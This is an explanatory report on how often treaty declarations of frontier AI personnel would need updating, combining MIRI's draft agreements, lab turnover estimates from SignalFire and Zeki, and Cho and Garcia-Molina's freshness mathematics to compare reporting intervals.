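# Keeping Declarations of AI Personnel Current as Staff Change Jobs and Found Companies

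## What personnel declarations are and what draft agreements say about them

A personnel declaration is a list of named people who work on AI projects that an international agreement restricts or monitors. These are called covered projects, and anyone whose role on one puts them on the list is a covered person. A state that has joined the agreement (a party) draws up the list and gives it to the verification authority, the body that checks whether parties keep their promises.

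No agreement limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is in force, and no state has ever handed over a list of its AI personnel. So far there are only a handful of proposals. Several come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff argue that AI far beyond human ability would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods.

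None of these proposals specifies what an entry would contain, so its contents have to be inferred from how inspectors would use it. They would need the person's name, a unique identifier (names repeat, and people transliterate them differently), the employer, the covered project, the role, the date the person started in that role, and the date the party last confirmed the entry. A way to contact the person would also help. The entry need not include salaries, home addresses or the content of anyone's research.

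The most direct use of a personnel declaration is to choose whom to interview. Without one, the inspected state decides whom the inspectors meet and can pick people who have nothing to tell them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes interviews as a way to find out whether researchers continued prohibited work after the restrictions took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

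A list also helps inspectors notice when people disappear from declared employers. Suppose thirty people who trained large models together leave one company within a month, and none of them appears at another declared employer. They may have founded a company or taken time off, or their government may have assigned them to undeclared work. Inspectors could conclude almost nothing from a single departure, but they would have reason to ask about thirty at once.

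Declarations also have an administrative use in telling people which rules bind them. A researcher cannot follow a rule, or report a breach of it, if nobody has explained it. Scher proposes outreach that would cover the restrictions, the penalties and the channels for whistleblowers. This would cost relatively little, though Scher notes that it would not verify anything by itself.

### Stale entries and omissions

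Suppose that on 1 January a party correctly declares all 100 people who work on a covered project. By 1 March six of them have left and eight new people have joined, but the party has reported none of these changes. The verification authority's list now contains fourteen errors: six stale entries, for people who no longer hold the declared post, and eight omissions, covered persons who are missing from the list. Comparing only the totals would show a discrepancy of two, because the list still has 100 names and the team now has 102 people.

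Stale entries and omissions do different damage. An inspector can find a stale entry by asking to see the person. At worst this wastes an afternoon, and it may start a useful inquiry into where the person went. Checking the list won't reveal an omission, because the missing person's name isn't on it. The inspector needs another source, such as a payroll, a colleague or an intercepted message.

So a state that wanted to hide a team would rather leave people off the list than leave them on too long. But outdated entries can also hide a team for a while. If the six leavers in the example joined the same secret project, the list would still show them in their old jobs until the next correction. The time between a change and its appearance on the list is the reporting lag.

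### The MIRI draft: deadlines for chips, none for people

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text. It sets out a full treaty, article by article, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and some kinds of AI research. A Coalition Technical Body would be the verification authority. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

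Article V sets strict rules for chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must register every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the connections between them. The party must then submit an updated register at least every 90 days. It must also give at least 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move.

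These duties show the two basic ways to keep a list current. The 90-day register is a periodic update, meaning a complete new list at fixed intervals. The 14-day notice is a notification, meaning a report of one change within a set number of days, in this case before the change happens.

Article IX covers people, and its drafting is much looser. Each party must create or empower a domestic agency to "maintain awareness of and relationships with" researchers who work close to the restricted field, so that the agency can tell them where the limits lie. That duty is binding, and an agency could hardly perform it without some list of its own, but the draft by Scher and colleagues does not oblige the party to pass such a list on. It only names mechanisms that the international technical body "could" adopt: interviews, auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of the employment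 status of researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The article sets no interval or notice period and does not say who would report a change of job. Unlike several other articles, it does not mark the missing detail for a future annex.

Part of the explanation must be that chips are easier to list than people. A chip has a serial number and stays where its owner puts it, and under Article V it counts as a working chip until the technical body certifies its destruction. Scher and colleagues' precedents for declarations also cover objects: the inventories of capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the site data that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged under the START I arms treaty of 1991. They cite one precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept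 former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

Article IX also differs from a declaration of current staff because it covers anyone who has *ever* worked on a restricted topic, whatever they do now. On such a list, a resignation would change the employer listed beside a person's name, but the name would stay. A declaration of the people now on covered projects would be shorter, and a resignation would remove the person's name. Negotiators would have to choose between these designs, and the choice affects how much work each job change creates.

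MIRI has also published a version of the treaty online, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same chip deadlines of 90 and 14 days, but its Article IX provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". MIRI's separate page for *Article IX* has the same wording. The November 2025 text does not include "whereabouts", and Scher and colleagues do not explain why. An agency can learn someone's employment status from a payroll or tax record. To know their whereabouts, it has to know where they physically are, even when they are travelling or between jobs, which comes close to surveillance. Whereabouts would be more useful for noticing that a team has vanished, because a government can easily give thirty people a respectable employer on paper.

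The versions also differ in who would see the information. In MIRI's online version, a new international agency under a council of fifteen states conducts the interviews. In the November text, the United States and China conduct them, and the researcher's home state may watch for misconduct. The technical body must also pass everything it receives, including declarations, to both governments unfiltered. Under those terms, personnel declarations would in effect give each country a directory of its chief rival's AI talent. Recruiters and intelligence officers could exploit that directory, so each government would probably fight to keep its own declaration short.

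The November paper is probably later than the online treaty. The treaty is undated, but its notes were written as if in August 2025, while the paper uses chip rental prices from October 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. That version omits the articles and refers readers to the full paper for them. In MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, Article IX still consists of mechanisms that the technical body "may implement", and nobody has added an interval for updating declarations of people.

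### How other proposals treat personnel

An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), has a short, explicit entry for "tracking of relevant personnel". Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They write that "various measures" could confirm that these people are not working on covert national projects, but they do not name the measures. They include the entry among methods for locating computing hardware, arguing that a state would struggle to build an advanced chip industry of its own without these experts.

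They say more about interviews, which should take place in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. They rate the feasibility of both interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year as "high". This means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and their time estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

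*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee the use of thousands of AI chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A register of staff is not one of the six, although interviewers would presumably want one. States could set up the human layers with little preparation, while the technical ones still need research. But nobody knows how well the human layers would work. An interview fails if the person can lie undetected, and a violator can limit the work to a few loyal people and watch them closely.

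Scher's 2026 paper comes closest to describing a personnel declaration. In a catalogue of 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, Scher writes that an agreement would likely require high-risk organisations *and individuals* to declare themselves to the verification authority and accept monitoring. The duty to declare would then fall mainly on the researcher or company rather than the state. This could keep the list more current, since the person changing jobs knows first. It would also require the authority to deal with thousands of people and companies instead of a few governments. Scher does not discuss what the declaration would contain or how often it would be renewed.

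### How many people a list would hold

Scher and colleagues give estimates for groups of very different sizes, all from 2025.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the field; one laboratory head's guess of under 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, plus an allowance for companies that publish none |
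| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No derivation given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Published headcounts, which add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site, students of a popular course |

The figure of 5,000 matters most for a declaration, and it is less certain than it looks. Scher and colleagues added up the people credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The sum is 2,708. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies may also have capable staff, so they raised the total to "on the order of 5,000". Almost half of the estimate is therefore an allowance for people they could not count.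 The sum also has the same faults as a personnel list. Someone who worked on Llama 3 and then moved to another of these companies could be counted twice, and people hired after a paper came out are missing.

Counts of the people who built a model can differ even when the names are public. Baker and colleagues also counted the contributors to Llama 3 and found 529, of whom 222 were "core" contributors. They left out external collaborators, which may explain why their count is thirty lower. They found 287 names for GPT-4, 85 of them core, and 1,254 for Gemini, 712 of them core. The companies define these categories differently. The lists also mostly omit suppliers' staff and the people who build and maintain data centres, some of whom might know of a violation.

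For the wider population, Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter. A declaration could plausibly list anywhere from 150 to 50,000 people, depending on where the negotiators draw the line. That choice also determines how serious an error is. Thirty people missing from a list of 5,000 are 0.6 per cent of it, which sounds tolerable, but if all thirty belong to a critical group of 150, a fifth of that group is missing.

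### The case against relying on a list

There is a serious argument that none of this deserves much effort. The violation that governments fear most is a secret project run by a state, and a state that hides a project will not declare its staff. Scher ranks eight mechanisms for finding covert projects in rough order of priority. Whistleblowers come first, intelligence gathering second, and interviews, the main use of a personnel list, fourth. Scher judges that the first two would probably be the most effective against such projects, and that the hardest problem is a data centre nobody knows about.

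The MIRI treaty also puts hardware first. Software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI, whereas AI chips pass through a few companies that inspectors can watch. Tracking researchers also carries a danger that tracking chips does not, because a government could abuse it for authoritarian ends, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge of their own treaty. And if AI systems take over most AI research, inspectors will learn less from a list of humans.

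Most of this is right for secret state projects, but chip monitoring can miss early research on algorithms. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, which is half the threshold at which Article V begins to apply. Researchers need more chips to test whether a small-scale success holds up in a large model, and they become easier to detect at that stage. But the early work could happen at a site that no chip register lists, and the researchers would then be the main thing left to track.

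A list also makes whistleblowers more useful. Article X of the MIRI draft protects anyone who reports the "falsification of declarations". Without a declaration, an insider who wants to expose a hidden team has to show that its work is prohibited, which may require technical evidence that is dangerous to carry out of the building. If the government has signed a list, the insider only needs to name a colleague who was wrongly left off it, and inspectors can check that claim. The list has to be recent, though, or the government can blame the omission on ordinary delay.

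## How often frontier AI staff join, leave and change jobs

Two rates determine how quickly a personnel declaration goes out of date. The departure rate, *d*, is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the current headcount, and it determines how quickly stale entries build up. The hiring rate, *a*, is the number who join in a year divided by the same headcount, and it determines how quickly omissions build up.

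AI companies rarely publish how often staff join or leave, so the estimates come from outsiders, mostly firms that collect people's public career profiles. These firms disagree about how many people leave, sometimes by a factor of more than two, but they all find that the fastest-growing labs hire several people for each one they lose.

### Departure rates from retention

The most widely quoted figures come from an annual report on tech talent by SignalFire (2025), an American venture capital firm that tracks careers. Among people each company had hired at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Some news reports have misstated this definition. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the 80 per cent as retention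 among people hired over the last two years, which would be a much easier test because some of them would have joined only a month before.

To get a yearly rate from these figures, suppose that everyone is equally likely to leave at any moment. The share of a group still present after *t* years is then e^(−*dt*). After two years the share is *S* = e^(−2*d*), and solving for *d* gives

*d* = −ln(*S*)/2

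where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI, ln(0.67) is −0.40, so *d* is 0.20, or 20 per cent a year. The same sum gives 11 per cent for Anthropic, 12 per cent for DeepMind and 22 per cent for Meta. Simply halving OpenAI's two-year loss of 33 per cent would give 16.5 per cent, which is too low, because the group shrinks and fewer people remain to leave in the second year.

The assumption of a constant departure rate is probably wrong, since new hires seem to leave faster than long-serving staff. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), just over 52 per cent of engineers at large technology companies stay for four years, equivalent to a constant departure rate of about 16 per cent a year. SignalFire (2026), the newest edition of the talent report, puts yearly attrition among all engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 per cent. The two samples differ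 in companies and years, so length of service may not explain the whole gap. Still, a rate measured on new hires probably overstates departures at a lab with many long-serving staff, such as DeepMind.

The retention figures also cover all employees, including those whom no agreement would ask a state to declare. Recruiters, other human-resources staff, accountants and lawyers make up about a sixth of the workforce at six frontier labs, according to SignalFire. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Anyone who leaves a company without updating their LinkedIn profile counts as retained.

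The data are ageing too. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the people in the Anthropic group were hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was much smaller than it is now. SignalFire's 2026 edition has no new two-year figures for the labs.

### Departure and hiring rates from growth

Zeki Data, a British data company, counts a group much closer to the one an agreement would cover. Its analysis, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), follows 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. That is about four times the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimated for the top AI companies, so Zeki must have used a broader set of jobs or companies. Zeki leaves out interns and customer-facing staff.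 It also leaves out managers and executives, so it misses people such as heads of research, who would surely belong on a personnel declaration.

Zeki calculates how many people arrive for each one who leaves. In 2025 this ratio, *r*, was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan also gives the yearly growth, *g*, of research and engineering headcount: roughly 152 per cent at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind. (The article's figure of 23 per cent for the whole sector is growth in hiring, which is a different quantity and cannot go into the sum below.)

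Together *r* and *g* are enough to find both rates. Headcount grows at the hiring rate minus the departure rate, *a* − *d*. Over one year this multiplies it by e^(*a*−*d*), which must equal 1 + *g*, so *a* − *d* = ln(1+*g*). The ratio of arrivals to departures means that *a* = *r* × *d*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*d* = ln(1+*g*)/(*r* − 1) and *a* = *r* × *d*

For OpenAI, ln(1.97) is 0.678. Dividing by 4.7 gives a departure rate of about 0.14, and multiplying that by 5.7 gives a hiring rate of about 0.82.

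| Company | *d* from SignalFire's retention | *d* from Zeki's growth and ratio | *a* from Zeki's growth and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Meta | 0.22 | No growth figure | No growth figure |

DeepMind's range is wide because it combines a ratio that fell to a sixth of its earlier level with a single average growth figure. The upper end holds only if DeepMind was still growing by 27 per cent a year in 2026, which is doubtful. If 12 per cent of its staff leave each year, as the retention data suggest, a ratio of 2 would mean growth of only about 13 per cent.

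### Why the two methods disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. SignalFire followed people the labs had hired by early 2023, while Zeki's ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic describe 2025. Zeki's growth rates, however, appear to be averages since 2022, so combining them with the 2025 ratios could make the estimated departure rates too high or too low. If OpenAI grew more slowly in 2025 than its average, its departure rate was below 0.14 and the two methods' results differ by more than the table shows. For the rate to be 0.20, OpenAI would have had to grow by about 156 per cent that year.

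The rates also cover different groups of staff. At the large technology companies, SignalFire found attrition of about 13 per cent in sales and design, against 9 per cent in engineering. If the labs follow the same pattern, a rate for all staff will be higher than a rate for researchers and engineers, as it is in the table for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public profiles probably miss more departures than arrivals. People who join OpenAI have good reason to announce it, but those who leave to rest, or to start a company that is still secret, may keep the old job on display for months. This would inflate Zeki's ratios and make the departure rates too low. Some departures are also hard to date. Nolan wrote in 2025 that DeepMind was reportedly enforcing noncompete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers, who kept their salaries but had no work to do. The same departure could fall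 in different years depending on whether an analyst uses the last day of work or the first day of the next job.

In August 2025 SignalFire estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives Meta's figure as two arrivals for each departure. Combined with Zeki's growth rate for Anthropic, a ratio of 3 would mean that 46 per cent of staff leave every year, which is inconsistent with SignalFire's finding that 80 per cent stay for two years. Perhaps Anthropic's engineering teams grew far more slowly than the research staff whom Zeki counted, or perhaps SignalFire or Zeki is missing many people from its data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Any departure rate between 5 and 25 per cent a year is defensible for a leading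 American lab, so the data don't justify quoting a single figure.

### Hires change the list more than departures do

Uncertainty about departures has little effect on the estimated hiring rate, as long as Zeki's growth figure is roughly right. The hiring rate *a* equals *d* plus ln(1+*g*), so it can't be lower than ln(1+*g*), which is 0.68 for OpenAI. A true departure rate of 0.05 would give OpenAI a hiring rate of 0.73, and a departure rate of 0.20 would give 0.88.

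A lab that started the year with 1,000 researchers and engineers and changed at OpenAI's estimated rates would lose about 206 people and gain 1,176, ending the year with 1,970. Some of the new people would have left again by then, but 56 per cent of the staff at the end of the year would have joined since it began. A verification authority that heard about every resignation on the day but asked about new staff only once a year would have no record of most of the lab's staff by December. This is a strong argument for frequent updates.

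Most staff changes at all four companies are arrivals. Departures make up one change in 23 at Anthropic, about one in seven at OpenAI, one in four at Meta and, on the latest figures, one in three at DeepMind. Press coverage gives the opposite impression because it reports the resignations of famous scientists but not the arrivals of unknown engineers. An unreported arrival is a bigger problem for the list than an unreported resignation, because it leaves someone out rather than just leaving a stale entry.

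All of these rates come from a hiring boom. An agreement that restricted frontier AI would presumably end much of the hiring, and at a lab with a constant headcount, departures would make up half of all changes. If covered projects shrank, departures would make up more than half. DeepMind has already moved some way in this direction without a treaty. Rules designed only for today's growth could work well for recording arrivals at a time when most changes are departures.

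### Teams can break up much faster than companies

A company-wide rate is a poor guide to turnover on any particular team. The 2023 paper that introduced Meta's Llama model had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at Meta when TechRepublic wrote about them. At Meta's overall retention rate, nine would have remained after two years. The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, has lost members more slowly. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 authors it counts on the 2021 paper have left. Over five years, that comes to about 12 per cent a year, the same as the rate calculated from DeepMind's retention figure.

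Both papers are famous, and their authors get more job offers than most people. But a list of the most critical staff would consist largely of such people, so its departure rate could be well above the company average. The available data also cover only changes of employer. When DeepMind moved AlphaFold authors to other projects, they remained employees, so turnover figures would not include the move.

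People also leave in groups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and three well-known colleagues left together to found a company. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, told Nolan that people who start their own companies are "bringing some of their friends with them".

At a lab with 2,000 researchers and engineers, about 23 people leave in an ordinary month if the annual departure rate is 0.14, and about 33 if it is 0.20. Inspectors looking for a vanished team would therefore find thirty departures in a month unremarkable, unless the thirty had worked together and did not turn up anywhere else.

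### Where leavers go and where recruits come from

Many people who leave one frontier AI company soon join another. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If all three companies declared their staff, 60 per cent of DeepMind's leavers would move from its declaration to another company's, and the authority could match the two entries. The other 40 per cent would take more work to trace, partly because some found or join start-ups that may not have declared anything yet.

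Staff can move between two labs much more in one direction than the other. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Some people also return to a former employer. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI days after announcing her departure, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. It would therefore make sense to keep a leaver's entry and add an end date, so that the same identifier can be used if they return.

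Matching works less well for recruits, because many come from outside frontier AI. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and SignalFire names Amazon, Microsoft and the payments company Stripe among the labs' main sources of staff. Most of these recruits would never have been on a personnel declaration, so their old employer would have no departure to report. The authority would depend entirely on the new employer, or its government, to report that they had started.

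### Chinese labs

There is much less evidence for China, and nearly all of it concerns DeepSeek. SignalFire left DeepSeek out of its retention study because the lab had not existed for the whole period. Analysts have instead used the author lists on DeepSeek's papers. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that 25 of the 391 authors on 27 technical papers have left. Two of the 15 who appear most often on the papers for three of DeepSeek's main models have left.

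DeepSeek's 6.4 per cent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent, because the first is a running total and the second is a yearly rate. If the average DeepSeek author had had two years in which to leave, 6.4 per cent would mean a departure rate of about 3 per cent a year. If the average was one year, the rate would be between 6 and 7 per cent. Both rates are low, and the rate of about 4 per cent that Zeki's data imply for Anthropic lies between them.

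Hires outnumber departures at DeepSeek too. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), found that the number of authors on its foundational papers grew from 223 to 356 in a year, even though they had tightened their criterion for inclusion. That is an increase of 133, compared with 25 known departures over the whole period the papers cover. A core group of 31 people appears on all seven papers.

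Author lists, however, are a poor record of who currently works at an organization. Names accumulate as papers come out and are never removed, and a new employee appears only when a paper is published, which may be many months after they start. The lists can also include people who have already left. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model lists ten former employees among nearly 300 contributors, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. By identifying them as former staff, DeepSeek voluntarily published something unusually close to a personnel declaration.

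DeepSeek may find it harder to keep its staff in future. KrASIA reports that at least five key researchers have left since mid-2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports that one of them, Guo Daya, could earn an average of 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year at ByteDance. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that DeepSeek has been trying to raise outside money mainly to persuade researchers to stay. All four new employers are Chinese, so a Chinese declaration that covered them would still include these researchers, under their new employers.

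Nobody seems to have published a departure or hiring rate for Alibaba's Qwen team or for ByteDance. ByteDance appears in this evidence only as a company that staff from other employers join. Someone could repeat the DeepSeek exercise with the contributors to the Qwen papers, but until then any rate for these two labs would be a guess. Under an agreement between the United States and China, outsiders would therefore know roughly how many changes to expect in the American declaration but have very little idea for most of the Chinese one.

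### Researchers who move to industry fade from public view

The counts above all depend on what people or companies make public, which can drop sharply when someone changes jobs. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published academic papers to US employment records, which show each person's employer in each quarter. It could therefore follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, even if they stopped publishing.

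One study compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with similar researchers who moved between academic jobs. This helps separate the effect of industry from the disruption of changing jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points. They took out far more patents, but their chance of taking out any in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, so patents would be an incomplete substitute for papers in tracking them.

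The moves in this comparison took place between 2004 and 2018, when the big labs published fairly freely. DeepMind has since introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers, so the drop in publishing may well be steeper now. The study also measures moves out of universities, whereas a researcher who moves from one secretive lab to another already publishes less, so their output has less room to fall. The data exclude people who have never written a paper, including many engineers.

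Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5 per cent of academic AI researchers held more than one job between 2017 and 2021, which they consider an undercount because their records miss consulting income. A professor could become a covered person through a second job, but a list with room for only one employer would show only the university. Names are also unreliable identifiers. The team could match only 63 per cent of author–paper pairs to an employment record, and about 16 per cent of authors had a first name or surname of a single letter.

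The employment records worked much better than the publications. They cover more than 95 per cent of private-sector jobs in the United States, and they show a change of employer within about three months, even if the person never publishes again. A government that wanted to keep its declaration current would already have most of the information it needed on who works where, though payroll data would not show which project a person works on. The verification authority would have these records only if the party agreed to share them.

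## Choosing how often to update the list

Search engines keep copies of web pages that change without warning, so they have to decide how often to fetch each page again. A verification authority with a personnel declaration has much the same problem and can use the same mathematics to answer it. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* defines the freshness of a copy as the share of its items that still match the original, and calculates how freshness falls between updates.

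### How errors build up after an update

Suppose that an employer's list is perfect on the day of an update. By the rule that the previous section applied to retention figures, e^(−*dt*) of the people on it remain after *t* years. The share of stale entries is therefore

1 − e^(−*dt*)

Cho and Garcia-Molina reach the same expression for web pages. They assume that each page changes at random times, independently of the others and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). To test this, they fetched about 720,000 pages from 270 websites every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted the assumption well.

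Omissions take one more step, because the number of staff changes too. If the employer starts with *N* people and hires at the rate *a*, its headcount after *t* years is *N*e^((*a*−*d*)*t*). Of these people, *N*e^(−*dt*) were there at the update and are on the list. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of current staff who are listed, e^(−*at*), so the share omitted is

1 − e^(−*at*)

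The departure rate cancels out because old and new staff leave at the same rate. The expression has the same form as Cho and Garcia-Molina's, although their database holds a fixed number of items and so has no omissions of this kind.

Both errors are largest just before the next update. If the list is updated every *T* years and *r* is the relevant rate multiplied by *T*, Cho and Garcia-Molina show that average freshness between updates is (1 − e^(−*r*))/*r*. The average error is 1 minus that. When the interval is short, errors grow almost linearly, so the average is about half the maximum.

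### Comparing the intervals

The base case assumes a departure rate of 0.20, the figure that SignalFire's retention data imply for OpenAI, and headcount growth of 23 per cent a year, slightly slower than DeepMind's. Adding ln(1.23), or 0.21, to the departure rate gives a hiring rate of 0.41. A faster case uses 0.82, the rate estimated for OpenAI.

| Reporting rule | Stale entries at worst (*d* = 0.20) | Omissions at worst (*a* = 0.41) | Omissions on average (*a* = 0.41) | Omissions at worst (*a* = 0.82) | Omissions on average (*a* = 0.82) |
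|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list every year | 18% | 34% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| Complete list every 90 days | 5% | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9% |
| Complete list every 30 days | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Notification of each change on day 10 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Under the notification rule, the list always shows the staff as they were ten days ago, so the error stays constant and the average error equals the maximum.

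In the base case, if an employer had 1,000 people at the last update, then 90 days later 48 of them have left and 101 current employees are missing from the list.

Negotiators could also start from the error they are willing to accept. To keep omissions below a share *x* at all times, the interval between lists must be no longer than −ln(1−*x*)/*a* years. In the base case, a limit of 10 per cent allows 94 days, 5 per cent allows 46 days, and 1 per cent allows 9 days. Doubling the hiring rate halves each interval.

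The limit should apply to the list just before an update, when it is most out of date, because an average can hide how poor the list has become. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that 80 per cent average freshness requires *r* to stay below 0.46. With a hiring rate of 0.41, updating every 13 months would meet that target, but more than a third of the staff would be missing from the list by the end of each interval.

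An agreement would also have to say how old the information may be when it arrives, because a party that compiles its lists slowly could meet every deadline and still undo most of the benefit of a short interval. If a party sends a list every 30 days but takes 30 days to compile it, the information in it will be 60 days old by the time the next list arrives. Omissions in the base case would then reach 6.5 per cent instead of 3.3.

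The rates could also be much higher just after an agreement takes effect. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If the number of covered staff fell by 90 per cent over the first year, with no hiring, the departure rate would be 2.3. A 90-day list would then be 43 per cent stale by the time its replacement arrived, and a 30-day list 17 per cent. Many of these people might move to permitted work at the same employer, but they would still have left covered projects. Quarterly lists are therefore a bad choice for the first year, even if they would be adequate later.

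The labs that hire fastest are not necessarily the ones that should update most often. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that, for a fixed number of web page fetches, fetching every page equally often always gives better average freshness than fetching each in proportion to its rate of change. In their example, one page changes nine times a day and another once a day, and the search engine can fetch only one page daily. Fetching the faster page is nearly useless because the copy will be wrong again within hours.

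People change jobs far less often than that, so every lab's list can be kept reasonably current. When updates are much more frequent than changes, the average error is about *a*/(2*f*), where *f* is the number of updates a year. For employers of equal size that share a fixed number of updates, the total error is smallest when *f* is proportional to the square root of *a*. A lab that hires four times as fast as another should therefore update twice as often. OpenAI's estimated hiring rate is two to three times DeepMind's, which would justify updating its list about one and a half times as often. A single deadline for every employer would lose little accuracy and would be much easier to enforce.

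### One employer's list and a combined list

The table describes one employer's list. If each company has its own list, a researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic causes two errors, a stale entry at DeepMind and an omission at Anthropic. If the authority combines the lists, the researcher still appears, but under the wrong employer.

According to Nolan's figures, 60 per cent of DeepMind's recent leavers went to three other large labs. If the same share holds across a combined list with the base-case rates, moves between listed employers account for 0.12 of the 0.20 departure rate, and exits from the list for 0.08. The hiring rate consists of the same 0.12 plus 0.29 for recruits from elsewhere. Just before a yearly update, 25 per cent of current staff would be missing from the combined list and 8 per cent would appear under a former employer. With updates every 90 days, the shares would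 be 7 and 3 per cent.

So combining the lists makes about a quarter of the omissions less serious, because the authority can ask the old employer or check a public profile to find someone who has moved to a rival. The benefit will be smaller if departing staff at other labs are more likely than DeepMind's to leave frontier AI.

### How current the list must be depends on its use

A somewhat outdated list is good enough for choosing people to interview. If inspectors pick 50 names at random just before a 90-day update is due, they should expect two or three of those people to have left, so they can draw a few reserve names in advance.

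Omissions are a more serious problem for interviews. In the base case, by the end of 90 days the list omits a tenth of the staff, all recent hires, so inspectors wouldn't know to interview them. If an employer put recent hires on a prohibited project, interviews with longer-serving staff might not reveal it. Inspectors could reduce the problem by asking a site for a fresh staff list on the day they arrive, which would cost much less than updating every list in the country more often.

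Noticing that a team has disappeared requires faster reporting. If thirty people leave together the day after a yearly update, the authority will not learn of it from the list for almost a year. For a departure on a random date, the average wait is half the reporting interval, plus the time it takes to compile the list. Half the interval is about six months for yearly lists, 45 days for 90-day lists and 15 days for monthly lists. Early work on algorithms needs few chips, so a hidden team could make real progress in 90 days. Monthly lists, or notifications within a week or two of a departure, would give inspectors a better chance of questioning former colleagues while they still remember what the team was planning.

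Cho and Garcia-Molina measure this kind of delay separately, as age, which is the time since the original changed, or zero for an item that is still correct. Two lists can each have 3 per cent of their entries wrong while one is a week behind and the other a year behind. The difference matters much less to interviewers than to anyone looking for a missing team.

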